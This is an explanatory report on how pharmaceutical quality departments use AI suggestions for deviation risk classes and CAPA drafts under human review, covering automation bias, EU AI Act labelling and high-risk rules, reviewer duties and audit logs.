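# AI suggestions under human review in regulated quality work: labels, reviewer duties and audit logs

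## What an AI advisory is and where it enters quality work

An AI advisory is AI output that has no effect until a person accepts it. Companies that make medicines, medical devices and other regulated products use advisories in their quality departments, where staff investigate production problems and decide how to respond. The software may suggest how serious a problem is, what caused it or how to prevent it from recurring. A qualified reviewer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion and is responsible for the result.

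Companies count on the reviewer to stop the software's mistakes before they affect a product. The reviewer therefore has to know which suggestions come from AI and what to check before accepting one. The company also needs records of how decisions were made, because an inspector may ask about one, perhaps years later.

### From a deviation to a released batch

Plants that make medicines follow quality rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP). A deviation is a recorded departure from an approved procedure or specification. Suppose a shift packing 5 mg tablets finds the leaflet for 50 mg tablets in a dozen cartons. A patient who followed that leaflet could take the wrong dose. The plant has to find out how the leaflets got there, whether more cartons have the same fault, and whether it can sell the batch.

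Deviation handling begins with a written report. ECA's *The true Effort behind a GMP Deviation*, a training organisation's guide to the European rules, starts from the expectation that a competent person approves any deviation in writing, usually in the batch record. Someone then judges how serious the event is, often by assigning a risk class such as low, medium or high. WHO (2013), the United Nations health agency, recommends this sorting so that plants can concentrate on the deviations that matter. The class determines how deep the investigation goes. A leaflet mix-up classed as "low" might get a short note and a reminder to the operator, while one classed as "high" gets a full inquiry. Setting the class too low therefore understates the event and also rules out the fuller investigation that might have exposed the mistake.

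Investigators next look for the root cause. Under the European Commission's *Chapter 1 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2013), they should identify the most likely cause if they cannot establish the true one, and they should not blame human error without first checking for faults in the process or procedure. In the packing hall, they should therefore check whether the clearance checklist mentioned the leaflet feeder before concluding that an operator failed to clear the line after the previous batch.

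The plant documents its response as a corrective and preventive action, or CAPA. Here it might add the feeder to that line's checklist and fit code scanners on its other lines. It should later check that the measures worked. The quality unit, the independent group that approves or rejects procedures, records and products, reviews and signs the file.

All this affects whether the batch can leave the plant. In the EU, a Qualified Person, who has personal legal responsibility, must certify every batch before sale, according to the UK medicines regulator's *Handling of unexpected deviations* (MHRA, 2016). The Qualified Person is usually not the reviewer of the advisory. After an unexpected deviation, the Qualified Person may still consider certifying the batch, but the company must investigate thoroughly and assess the effect on quality, safety and efficacy. Manufacturers also review all significant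 deviations together, normally once a year. An event that somebody wrongly classed as low may never be included in that review.

### Where AI makes suggestions

Much of this work is reading old reports and writing new ones, and AI is now used at several points in it. FUJIFILM Biotechnologies, a contract manufacturer, uses generative AI to help staff write consistent reports, search roughly two decades of records and find possible causes of deviations, according to Health Data Management's *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations* (2026). People check the evidence and close the case. Mike Tomasco, the company's chief digital and information officer, gave no error rate for the AI's suggestions and no measurement of the time saved.

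Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, describe software that groups similar deviations and suggests corrective and preventive actions. It is unclear how many plants use such tools. The paper reports that 35% of companies are piloting or using AI, but this figure concerns the monitoring of production processes and rests on sources such as Forbes. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists AI uses that companies have discussed with regulators, including generative AI for drafting technical documents. Its manufacturing entries are mostly confidential and mention no deviation tool.

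Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives the most detailed account in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company had built a tool that read the incident description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, proposed a risk class and drafted the CAPA content. The quality team approved each class. A periodic review later compared several months of results by site and found that one site's deviations had always been classed as low or medium. That site packed medicines, but the model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site. It relied on words such as "sterile" and never rated a report without them above medium. Several of the packing site's deviations should have been classed as high.

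At its simplest, such a tool reads a deviation report, proposes a risk class of low, medium or high, and drafts the CAPA text. We call this the deviation tool. A reviewer accepts, changes or rejects both the risk class and the draft. Given the leaflet report, the deviation tool might propose "low" and draft a CAPA that consists of retraining the operator.

### Advisories, automated decisions and signed drafts

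The proposed class is an advisory because nothing happens to the deviation until the reviewer acts. If the company let the software close every "low" case unread, the same output would be an automated decision. Smaller changes to the workflow can have the same effect. For example, a company might let the proposed class stand unless somebody objects within two days, or send "low" cases to a slower queue before anyone has looked at them. Either way, the output takes effect without anyone accepting it, even if the screen labels it an advisory.

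The industry uses "human-in-the-loop" for an arrangement in which a model gives input to a decision that a person makes. Romero-Obon and colleagues also apply the term to systems that learn from people's corrections, which the deviation tool does not have to do.

The CAPA text also begins as an advisory, but it becomes part of the company's GMP records when the reviewer signs it. Any errors of detail enter the record with it, and an inspector will read it as the company's own account. Kayla Britt, in Med Device Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Classify*, gives the example of a pilot run in which a language model cites a superseded procedure in a draft deviation summary. A reviewer has more to check in such text than in a one-word risk class, because a page of fluent text may contain dozens of claims, and the signature covers all of them, including those the reviewer did not correct.

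### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. People who follow wrong advice make an error of commission, and people who miss something because the system did not flag it make an error of omission.

Both errors can happen with the leaflets. Suppose the deviation tool proposes "low". The report states that the leaflets give the dose for another strength, which is enough to see that the class is wrong. If the reviewer approves it anyway, that is a commission error. Now suppose the tool correctly proposes "high", but its CAPA draft covers only the batch in which the shift found the leaflets. The same line packed two other batches that night. The reviewer would normally have checked them but, with no prompt on the screen, does not, which is an omission error.

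A wrong approval does not prove automation bias. The reviewers in the Pharmaceutical Online case saw one plausible class at a time, and the pattern emerged only over months. They may have relied too much on the tool, or they may have lacked the information to do better. Bhandari does not compare the classes they approved with those they would have chosen unaided, so the case does not show which explanation is right. The difference matters because telling reviewers to take more care helps only if they could have seen the error.

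### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If a plant licenses the deviation tool from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the plant's owner is the deployer.

A manufacturer that builds the tool and puts it into service under its own name, for its own staff, has both roles. It does not have to sell the tool, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. It is still the provider if it hires a contractor to write the code. Bhandari's client had built its own classifier and would have both roles. The individual reviewer, as an employee, does not have either role.

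A company needs to know its role before it can work out its duties. The transparency duties in Article 50, for example, fall partly on providers and partly on deployers. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* reports that the Commission has published guidelines for both.

### Logs and audit trails

A log is the automatic record of what an AI system received, produced and displayed. An audit trail is the secure, time-stamped history of who created, changed or deleted a regulated record, so even a complete audit trail may not include what the AI suggested.

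Suppose a reviewer opens the leaflet case at 10:02, sees that the model has proposed "low", changes the class to "high" and signs at 10:15. If the software writes the class into the deviation record only at signature, the only relevant entry in the audit trail is that the reviewer entered "high" at 10:15. An inspector could not tell from this entry that a model had been used, let alone that it had proposed "low". A good log would contain the report text given to the model, the model's version, its proposal and the time the proposal appeared on screen. But the log alone would not establish who signed or whether someone later altered the record.

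The literature does not always distinguish logs from audit trails. Romero-Obon and colleagues recommend "audit logging" of all interactions between people and the AI system, including overrides, in which a reviewer rejects or changes an advisory. Such logging would include material from both records. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, the classes of system on which it places special duties, while audit trails fall under the rules on GMP records. The draft revision of *Annex 11*, the GMP text on computerised systems from PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, has a section on audit trails.

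### Rules in force, in draft and postponed

The AI Act applies to AI systems across all sectors. The chapters and annexes of the EU GMP guide interpret the binding directives on manufacturing medicines. In the United States, Title 21 of the federal regulations sets rules for drug quality in Parts 210 and 211, electronic records and signatures in Part 11, and medical device quality in Part 820.

| Rules | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
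|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general | Duties of providers and deployers | In force since 1 August 2024; most rules apply since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Oversight, logging, documentation | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I |
| EU GMP Chapter 1 | Quality system, deviations, CAPA | In operation since 31 January 2013; revision under way |
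| EU GMP Chapter 4 | Documentation | In force; revised text in draft |
| EU GMP Annex 11 | Computerised systems | 2011 version in force; revised text in draft |
| EU GMP Annex 16 | Batch certification | In force |
| EU GMP Annex 22 | Artificial intelligence | Draft; publication planned for early 2027 |
| US 21 CFR Parts 210 and 211 | Drug manufacture | In force |
| US 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records and signatures | In force |
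| US 21 CFR Part 820 | Device quality systems | Current version in force since 2 February 2026 |

The AI Act dates come from a calendar that IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, compiled for pharmaceutical companies. The date for the US device rule, which now incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, comes from ifeed, an anonymous site on regulated quality work.

The drafts need the most care, because people cite them as if they were already in force. Romero-Obon and colleagues describe what Annex 22 "explicitly mandates", but it was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. Regulators had hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. The revision of Annex 11 was further from completion in the spring. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that the drafters had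 sorted about 2,900 comments but had not yet reviewed them in detail. Until they finish, plants work under the 2011 version.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts establish what a company must do, and drafts show what regulators are considering. A company cannot learn from either whether a reviewer who follows every clause will notice a wrong risk class.

Mathematical models calculate what follows from assumed rates. If the deviation tool misclassifies 50 of 1,000 reports and reviewers correct 30 of those, 20 reports stay misclassified. The arithmetic is correct, but the 30 is a guess until somebody measures the catch rate, the share of wrong advisories that the reviewer detects and corrects.

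Controlled experiments can measure how advice, or a label on it, affects errors. Researchers give advice to only some participants, or label it for only one group, and random assignment lets them attribute a clear difference in errors to the advice or the label. Volunteers in a one-hour session may not behave like quality staff in their third year with the same tool.

Field data come from those staff, but often nobody knows the right answer to the cases they handled. An override rate of 2% could mean that the tool is almost always right or that reviewers have stopped reading. Companies can address this by placing known wrong cases, called seeded errors, in the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer corrects.

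Case reports such as Bhandari's show that a failure can happen and sometimes how it happened, but not how often such failures occur. Consultants and inspectors write up the failures they find, while few people publish accounts of the months when a tool and its reviewers got everything right.

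## When EU law requires an AI suggestion to be labelled

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the EU's general labelling rules for AI, and many AI suggestions inside a quality department fall outside them. Article 50(1) requires providers to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes and some of the texts they publish to inform the public. Article 50(3) covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which are not part of deviation handling.

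The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before Article 50 began to apply. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only from their formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, refers to them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. A company that cites a paragraph of the July text, the Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), in a procedure should check its number and wording against the adopted version.

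The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter because the Commission wrote them partly for the authorities that enforce Article 50. Those authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

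The provider must tell people they are interacting with an AI system and mark its output in a machine-readable format, so a plant that built its own deviation tool must do both itself. A plant also has these duties if it trains a vendor's generative system further on its own deviation reports and puts the result into service under its own name, because the European Commission treats it as the provider of a new system.

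### When a reviewer interacts with AI

Article 50(1) applies only if the provider intends an AI system to interact directly with natural persons (human beings).

The European Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange in which a person supplies input and the system responds. One prompt and one reply can be enough. The exchange is direct if it happens in real time or close to it, with nobody in between. A customer who receives an email from a service agent is therefore not interacting directly with the AI that helped the agent write it. An automatic out-of-office email does not count either, because it is not an AI system. Professionals are natural persons too, so the duty can still apply to a tool that only employees use.

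The Commission puts backend decision-support systems outside Article 50(1) if the user sees the output but cannot interact with the system. A reviewer who sees "low" beside a deviation report and can only accept it or choose another class is in that position, because choosing "high" changes the record but produces no response from the model.

The boundary is less clear than the example suggests. The most plausible reading is that the system has to respond to the person, and that processing a document somebody wrote for another purpose is not enough. An operator who reports the wrong leaflets is writing to the quality department, and the model only processes the report. Somebody typed the report and the model returned a class, which resembles one prompt and one reply, but the Commission also excludes spam filters and single-turn route planners, which turn an input into an output in much the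 same way.

Small features can determine whether a tool counts as interacting with a person. If the reviewer can type "Why low?" and get an answer, the tool interacts. Bhandari's classifier probably interacted with the person reporting an incident if its questions depended on that person's earlier answers. That person may have been a packing operator with no training in AI. A reviewer's later approval of the class would not release the company from the duty. The Commission warns against using the mere possibility of human review to avoid it.

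### When the AI is obvious

Providers need not tell people that they are interacting with an AI system if this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a phrase from EU consumer law. The provider has to work out who will use the system, including foreseeable users it did not have in mind, and what an average member of that group would realise. People who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one, and the European Commission wants the exception limited to cases where almost no doubt remains.

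Even so, the Commission accepts that an internal assistant can qualify if its users are properly trained, AI-literate and aware that they are using AI for internal purposes, such as compliance. RAPS, which writes for regulatory affairs professionals, picks out the similar example of systems that support diagnosis and are meant only for trained health professionals. In both cases, the users know the tool and the work, so they have no reason to think a colleague is answering.

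The exception therefore depends on who the users are, and running the software on an internal network is not enough to qualify. The Commission gives a helpdesk chatbot as one counterexample, because users may mistake its replies for a person's. The same problem would arise with a deviation assistant whose answers appear in the same message window as those of human colleagues, or with one that the plant opened to temporary packing staff before training them.

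The provider must be able to demonstrate that it is obvious to users that they are interacting with AI. A manufacturer that built its own assistant could do this with training records and a list of who has access. A vendor with fifty client companies knows much less about its clients' staff and would be wise to include the notice from the start.

### Notices that do not count

Where the duty applies, the notice must reach each person by the time of that person's first interaction. A reviewer who joins in March needs it in March, even if the rest of the team saw it at launch. It must be noticeable, easy to understand and easy to tell apart from everything else on the screen. The European Commission lists several forms of notice that are insufficient on their own:

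- a statement that appears only in terms and conditions, a web address or documentation
- a watermark or metadata that the user cannot perceive
- an ambiguous signal, such as the word "assistant", or a human-like figure that could mislead
- a general statement, such as "Services on this website use AI", that does not identify the particular outputs or interactions
- a technical description, such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), that does not explain what this means for the user

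Quality departments are most likely to misapply the item on documentation, because they often meet a requirement by adding a paragraph to a procedure. A sentence in the user manual may support the on-screen notice but cannot replace it. The assistant must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks.

The Commission also warns that too many notices can cause "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a message they see all the time. It therefore wants disclosures to suit the context and audience, and thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will probably be enough in most cases. It reserves periodic reminders for riskier settings, such as health or legal advice, or long exchanges with vulnerable people.

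A reviewer who handles forty deviations a week would see an identical yellow banner about two thousand times a year. The Commission does not say how many repetitions are too many. Its warning is a good reason not to show the same banner on every case, but it includes no guidance on what a company should show instead.

### Machine-readable marks on generated text

A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can find and read. It may be metadata attached to a file, a watermark hidden in the content or a cryptographic proof of where the content came from. Most such marks are invisible to readers, so they do not inform the reviewer's decision. Someone with the right software can use them later to check whether a text came from AI.

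Article 50(2) requires the provider to supply a means of detecting the mark as well as the mark itself. The solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A provider may rely on marking built in by the supplier of the underlying model, but it remains responsible for the result. Text is difficult to mark in practice. For example, metadata in a document file is normally lost when an investigator pastes a paragraph into the deviation record.

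Under Article 50(2), whether a text needs a mark depends on what the AI did to it. Spell-checking and grammar correction are exempt because they do not change the substance, style or meaning. A summary is new text that selects and rewords the original, which can change its meaning. The European Commission therefore lists AI summaries among the outputs that need marking, along with rewriting that goes beyond minor polish. It lists translations and transcriptions as exempt. A mistranslated dose could do as much harm as a bad summary, but Article 50(2) is meant to show where content came from, not whether it is correct.

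Several ordinary functions of quality software fall on one side or the other:

- Copying the batch number, line and time from a report into separate fields is extraction, which needs no mark as long as the system does not summarise.
- A single word or an interface label, such as "low", is too short to need one.
- A paragraph that explains why the class is "low" is generated text and does need one, unless an exemption applies.
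- A CAPA draft that the reviewer has partly rewritten still counts as synthetic, because the rule also covers text that mixes human and AI writing.

Tools that help staff write consistent reports, like the one at FUJIFILM Biotechnologies, may or may not fall under the labelling exemption for standard editing. Fixing the grammar of an investigator's account is standard editing, but restructuring it to match the house style may not be.

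### The exemption for internal technical output

Paragraph 87 of the July text matters most to manufacturers. It removes the need for marking and detection in some industrial and business-to-business applications, where the European Commission sees little benefit in them. Public and consumer-facing systems cannot qualify. For other systems, three conditions must all be met:

1. The output is strictly technical. The Commission's examples include engineering designs, technical instructions and internal documentation processes.
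2. Only a limited, pre-defined number of people, acting professionally within the provider's and deployer's organisations, are meant to see and process it.
3. Nobody intends to share it outside the company or to make it usable by outsiders, and safeguards such as role-based access guard against foreseeable misuse.

Suppose the deviation tool drafts a CAPA that only the plant's twelve investigators and reviewers can open. The draft appears to meet all three conditions because the text is technical, the readers are known in advance, and access controls keep it internal. If an investigator pastes the report into a public chatbot, paragraph 87 does not apply, and the chatbot's provider has to mark the answer.

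The third condition is hard to apply to GMP work. A deviation file is an internal document, but an inspector may ask to read it, and a contract manufacturer may have to send it to the client whose product it makes. Paragraph 87 does not mention inspections. One can argue that the company writes the draft to run its own plant, and that an inspector's right of access does not mean the draft is intended for sharing. One can also argue that companies keep GMP records partly so that inspectors can read them. The first argument seems better for a working draft, but the second becomes stronger once the text is part of the signed file. The exemption clearly does not apply where a client will routinely receive the file. Since the same software usually produces both exempt and non-exempt text, a provider would do better to mark all of it than to sort drafts by their likely readers.

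The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that providers placed on the market or put into service from that date. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act, gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* notes that this was the only Article 50 duty the EU deferred. The provider of a chat assistant already in use in July therefore had until December to mark its output, but the duty to tell users they were interacting with an AI still applied from 2 August. Companies do not have to mark text that their tools generated before 2 August.

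### Published text and real human review

Article 50(4), the rule that requires a visible label on text, rarely applies to a quality department's work. It covers text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission considers text published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can access it. Professional correspondence and publications on a company's internal network do not qualify. Even in a company with 30,000 employees, a deviation summary on the intranet would not count as published, because its readers all belong to one closed organisation.

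A label may be required, however, if the wrong leaflets reach pharmacies and the company posts an AI-drafted warning on its website, because the warning is public and concerns public health. The company must label it as AI-generated unless the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission says the name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy for the public to find.

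Paragraphs 134 to 136 of the July text say that human review requires one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the content, and at a minimum to check the facts. Correcting the spelling, having a review policy, running an automated check or giving cursory approval is not enough. In one of the Commission's examples of inadequate review, a second AI system reviews and edits articles and a human editor then checks only the grammar. If AI makes a substantive change after the human has signed off, the text again counts as AI-generated and the exception no longer applies.

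None of this binds the reviewer of an internal deviation, but a company can use it to define a real review. For the CAPA draft in the leaflet case, examining the substance means comparing the leaflet with the carton, finding out what else ran on the line that night and asking whether retraining the operator would prevent a repeat. Confirming that every field contains text, fixing a typing error and signing is only a formal check. The rule about later changes is also useful here. If the software offers to reword the draft after approval, the reviewer should have to approve it again.

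The test has a gap for this purpose because it describes what a reviewer does, not how many errors the reviewer finds. An expert can examine a draft carefully and still miss the two other batches. The order of events also differs in quality work. A proper review of public text makes the label unnecessary, since the reader can rely on whoever took responsibility, but the reviewer of an advisory needs the label before the review to know what kind of text they are reading.

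### The code of practice

On 10 June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies carry out the marking and public labelling duties (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Providers that sign it are expected to offer detection tools to users, authorities and others (Jones Day, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). An agency that received an investigation report could, in principle, use such a tool to check it for a mark.

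The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* advises deployers on the design and placement of labels, with an optional EU icon in three variants. Signatories also commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* in the media-law bulletin IRIS Legal Observations.

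Authorities will focus on whether companies that signed the code keep their commitments. A company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. The code does not cover the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. For that duty, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* lets companies choose suitable measures, taking the guidelines into account. A manufacturer whose generative tool writes text for outside readers has some reason to study the provider's part of the code, but a plant that only displays risk classes to its own staff has almost no reason to do so.

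### Three versions of the deviation tool

The duties differ across three versions of the tool. The first shows a risk class as a badge beside the report. The second is a chat assistant that discusses the case with the reviewer. The third writes an investigation summary, which the company sends to a medicines regulator.

| Version | Notice of interaction, Article 50(1) | Machine-readable mark, Article 50(2) | Visible public label, Article 50(4) |
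|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-class badge | No: the reviewer only sees the output | No: a single word is too short | No: internal |
| Chat assistant | Yes, unless the AI is obvious to trained, AI-literate users | Yes, unless all three conditions for internal technical output are met | No: internal |
| Summary sent to a regulator | No: the regulator reads a document and does not interact with the tool | Yes: the text leaves the company | No, unless the company also publishes it to inform the public |

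Article 50 does not require any label for the badge, although the class may determine whether anyone looks for more wrong leaflets. The legal duties depend on the output's form and audience, not on its effect on the patient.

The chat assistant is subject to the most duties, but a well-run plant may have to do little to meet them. If only trained reviewers can open it, it is probably obvious to them that they are dealing with an AI, and if they don't share its answers with anyone else, paragraph 87 probably exempts the text. Neither exception applies if the plant gives its clients a login.

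The provider must ensure that the summary carries a machine-readable mark, even though a reviewer corrected and signed it. Human review lifts the duty to label published text under Article 50(4), but Article 50(2) has no such exception. Nobody has to tell the regulator in words that AI wrote the first draft, so an official who does not run a detection tool may never know.

### A label the company chooses

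A system that complies with Article 50 may also be high-risk, in which case Article 14 separately requires human oversight. But for most internal advisories, the label on the screen is the company's own decision.

There is a good case for having one on every advisory, including the badge. A reviewer who takes "low" for a colleague's considered judgement may check it less, or check the wrong things. The purpose of the notice in Article 50(1), as the European Commission describes it, is to help people avoid overreliance and decide how far to trust an output. The words "AI-generated" do only part of that job, because they do not tell the reviewer what the model had to go on. A useful label would give the origin of the suggestion, its status, its limits and the reviewer's task. For the leaflet case, it might read:

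> **AI suggestion: risk class LOW.** The deviation tool proposed this class from the text of the incident report. It has no effect until you accept or change it. The tool had no access to the batch record or to other batches from this line, and few of its training reports came from packing. Before you decide, check whether the fault could harm a patient and which other batches it could have reached.

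The label belongs next to the class, where the reviewer makes the decision. The origin and status can stay the same on every case, in a small fixed position. The limits and the task should change with the case, or reviewers will soon stop reading them. For example, the sentence about packing should not appear on a sterile-site deviation. In Bhandari's case, that sentence might have led reviewers to question a long run of low and medium classes from the packing site, but only an experiment could show whether such a warning changes what people approve.

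The CAPA draft needs a different task line, because the signature covers the whole text: "Check each fact, procedure number and date against the file. You are responsible for everything you sign." The summary for the regulator has a reader who was not part of the review, so the company could add a sentence of its own:

> We used an AI system to draft this summary from our deviation file. [Name, position] checked each statement against the file on [date] and is responsible for the content.

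The company should use that sentence only if the named person did the checking. A reviewer who only checked the summary's style before signing it would not meet the standard in paragraphs 134 and 135, and the sentence would then mislead the regulator about what it was meant to disclose.

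## When an advisory is high-risk under the AI Act, and what its overseers must be able to do

A tool labelled "advisory" can still be high-risk under the AI Act. The Act counts recommendations among the typical outputs of an AI system and classifies a system by its provider's intended use. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses, because a reviewer's approval changes neither the tool's purpose nor the area in which people use it. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so providing that oversight does not remove a system from the high-risk class.

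The deviation tool is very probably not high-risk, because the manufacture of medicines is on neither of the Act's two lists. A tool that proposed dismissing employees would be high-risk, even with the same "accept" button.

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026. The consultation was due to end on 23 July, according to the Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The guidelines will not be binding even when they are final, and the draft quotes a definition of "safety component" that the EU changed in July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, therefore goes too far in *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) when it calls the draft the reference text for every classification decision.

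### Two routes into the class

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows harmonised standards, the official technical standards. The European Commission thinks the AI is still high-risk if the manufacturer chooses this option.

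Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk under this provision, a system must be intended for one of the specific uses listed, not just operate in one of these areas.

The provider sets the intended purpose through everything it publishes about the system, including instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor that advertises its quality software for "any analysis of your people and processes" may therefore bring it into Annex III. The European Commission would not accept an exclusion in the terms of service if the marketing promotes the excluded use. The customer can change the classification too. If a plant repurposes a vendor's deviation tool to rate its operators, the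 plant may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties of that role.

### Safety functions and quality control

Under Article 3(14), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component without a safety function is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The provider's stated purpose therefore decides whether a component has a safety function, but not whether its failure would be dangerous.

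The European Commission illustrates the difference with gas appliances. An AI system that makes a boiler burn more efficiently is meant to save energy, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. An AI system that only plans heating times around the household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold morning or a higher bill. Failure includes wrong outputs, such as a missed detection, as well as breakdowns. The danger must be more than theoretical.

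The draft guidelines also exclude quality control of non-safety aspects from safety functions. The Digital Omnibus added a similar rule to the Act. Under the new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, user assistance, automation and similar purposes are not safety components. Under Article 6(1b), they still count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. In *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the law firm Abreu Advogados advises providers to recheck systems they had classified as safety components under the old definition.

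The "quality control" exemption in Article 6(1a) covers only the non-safety aspects of a quality department's work, such as judging whether the logo on a carton is straight. The deviation tool could not rely on it, because judging whether a patient could take the wrong dose is a safety matter. The tool does not need the exemption, because it is not part of the tablets, and medicines law is not in Annex I. This outcome results from how the EU divides up its product laws and does not mean that a wrong risk class is harmless.

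The result would probably be the same for a factory that makes infusion pumps. The pump is an Annex I product, but software that sorts the factory's deviation reports is not part of the pump.

### Exceptions for Annex III systems

Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out of the high-risk class. It does not help a system that is high-risk because of Annex I. The provider has to show that the system is intended for at least one of the following:

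- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching

Vendors of advisory tools are most likely to claim the exception for "preparatory" tasks, which the European Commission reads narrowly. A system may supply general background, such as the relevant legal provisions or internal guidelines. Once the provider intends it to recommend an outcome or assess the particular case, its role becomes decisive and the exception no longer applies. For example, a tool that finds the disciplinary policy for a manager could qualify, but not one that suggests a written warning.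 Most advisories are recommendations about a particular case, so this exception will rarely cover them.

The exceptions for checking human work apply only if a person finishes the assessment before the system checks it. The tool may then flag an error or a contradiction in the finished appraisal, but it may not propose a substantially different result. When it compares a decision with past ones, it should explain any discrepancy it flags so that a person can reconsider the original evidence. The same output would be a recommendation if the manager saw it before forming a view.

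A system cannot qualify for an exception if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Splitting a tool into harmless-looking modules doesn't make it eligible if together they influence the decision. A provider that qualifies for an exception must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

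### The deviation tool and two variants

The deviation tool assesses events and batches. Its draft may mention an operator and even recommend retraining that person, but the provider does not intend the tool to evaluate staff. It remains outside Annex III as long as that is true. Adding a report called "human errors by operator" could bring it under Annex III, even if the model stayed the same.

Suppose AI inside an infusion pump suggests a dose rate and a nurse confirms it. This is also an advisory, and a wrong rate could injure the patient. Whether a failure endangers someone depends partly on how much influence the system has over the hazard, so the manufacturer might argue that the nurse's check reduces that influence. The argument is weak if the nurse has no independent way to see that the rate is wrong. It is irrelevant if the software is itself a medical device, because then it does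 not have to be a safety component to be high-risk. Device law requires third-party assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions, so the system would normally be high-risk, with duties from 2 August 2028.

The European Commission may limit those duties before they apply. The European Parliament and Council told it to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it can limit the Act's requirements because product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission can limit the requirements in Articles 13 and 14, on instructions and human oversight, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

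The other variant reads deviation records and shows a supervisor an error score for each packing operator. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers, and the European Commission counts the quality of work as performance. The Commission also thinks that monitoring or evaluation alone is enough, even if pay and working hours stay the same. The tool is therefore high-risk from 2 December 2027. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply because the tool profiles the operators. Under Article 26(7), the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

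The Commission excludes systems that employers use exclusively to meet external legal obligations, provided they do not also use them to evaluate staff. A manufacturer might rely on this exclusion because GMP obliges it to investigate human error, but investigating a deviation fits the exclusion better than ranking the people involved does. The draft guidelines would also not treat software as high-risk if it warns the operator that a leaflet code does not match but does not pass the warning to anyone else in the company.

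If a plant uses AI to rate reviewers by the share of errors they catch, that AI could be a high-risk system for monitoring workers, even though the deviation tool whose output they review is not high-risk. Using a spreadsheet to count the seeded errors each reviewer corrects would not raise this problem, because a simple count is not an AI system.

### Five abilities on the reviewer's screen

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Digital Omnibus did not amend this article. Article 14 does not bind the provider of an ordinary deviation tool, but it is a useful specification for such a tool. The same screen shows what each ability would involve.

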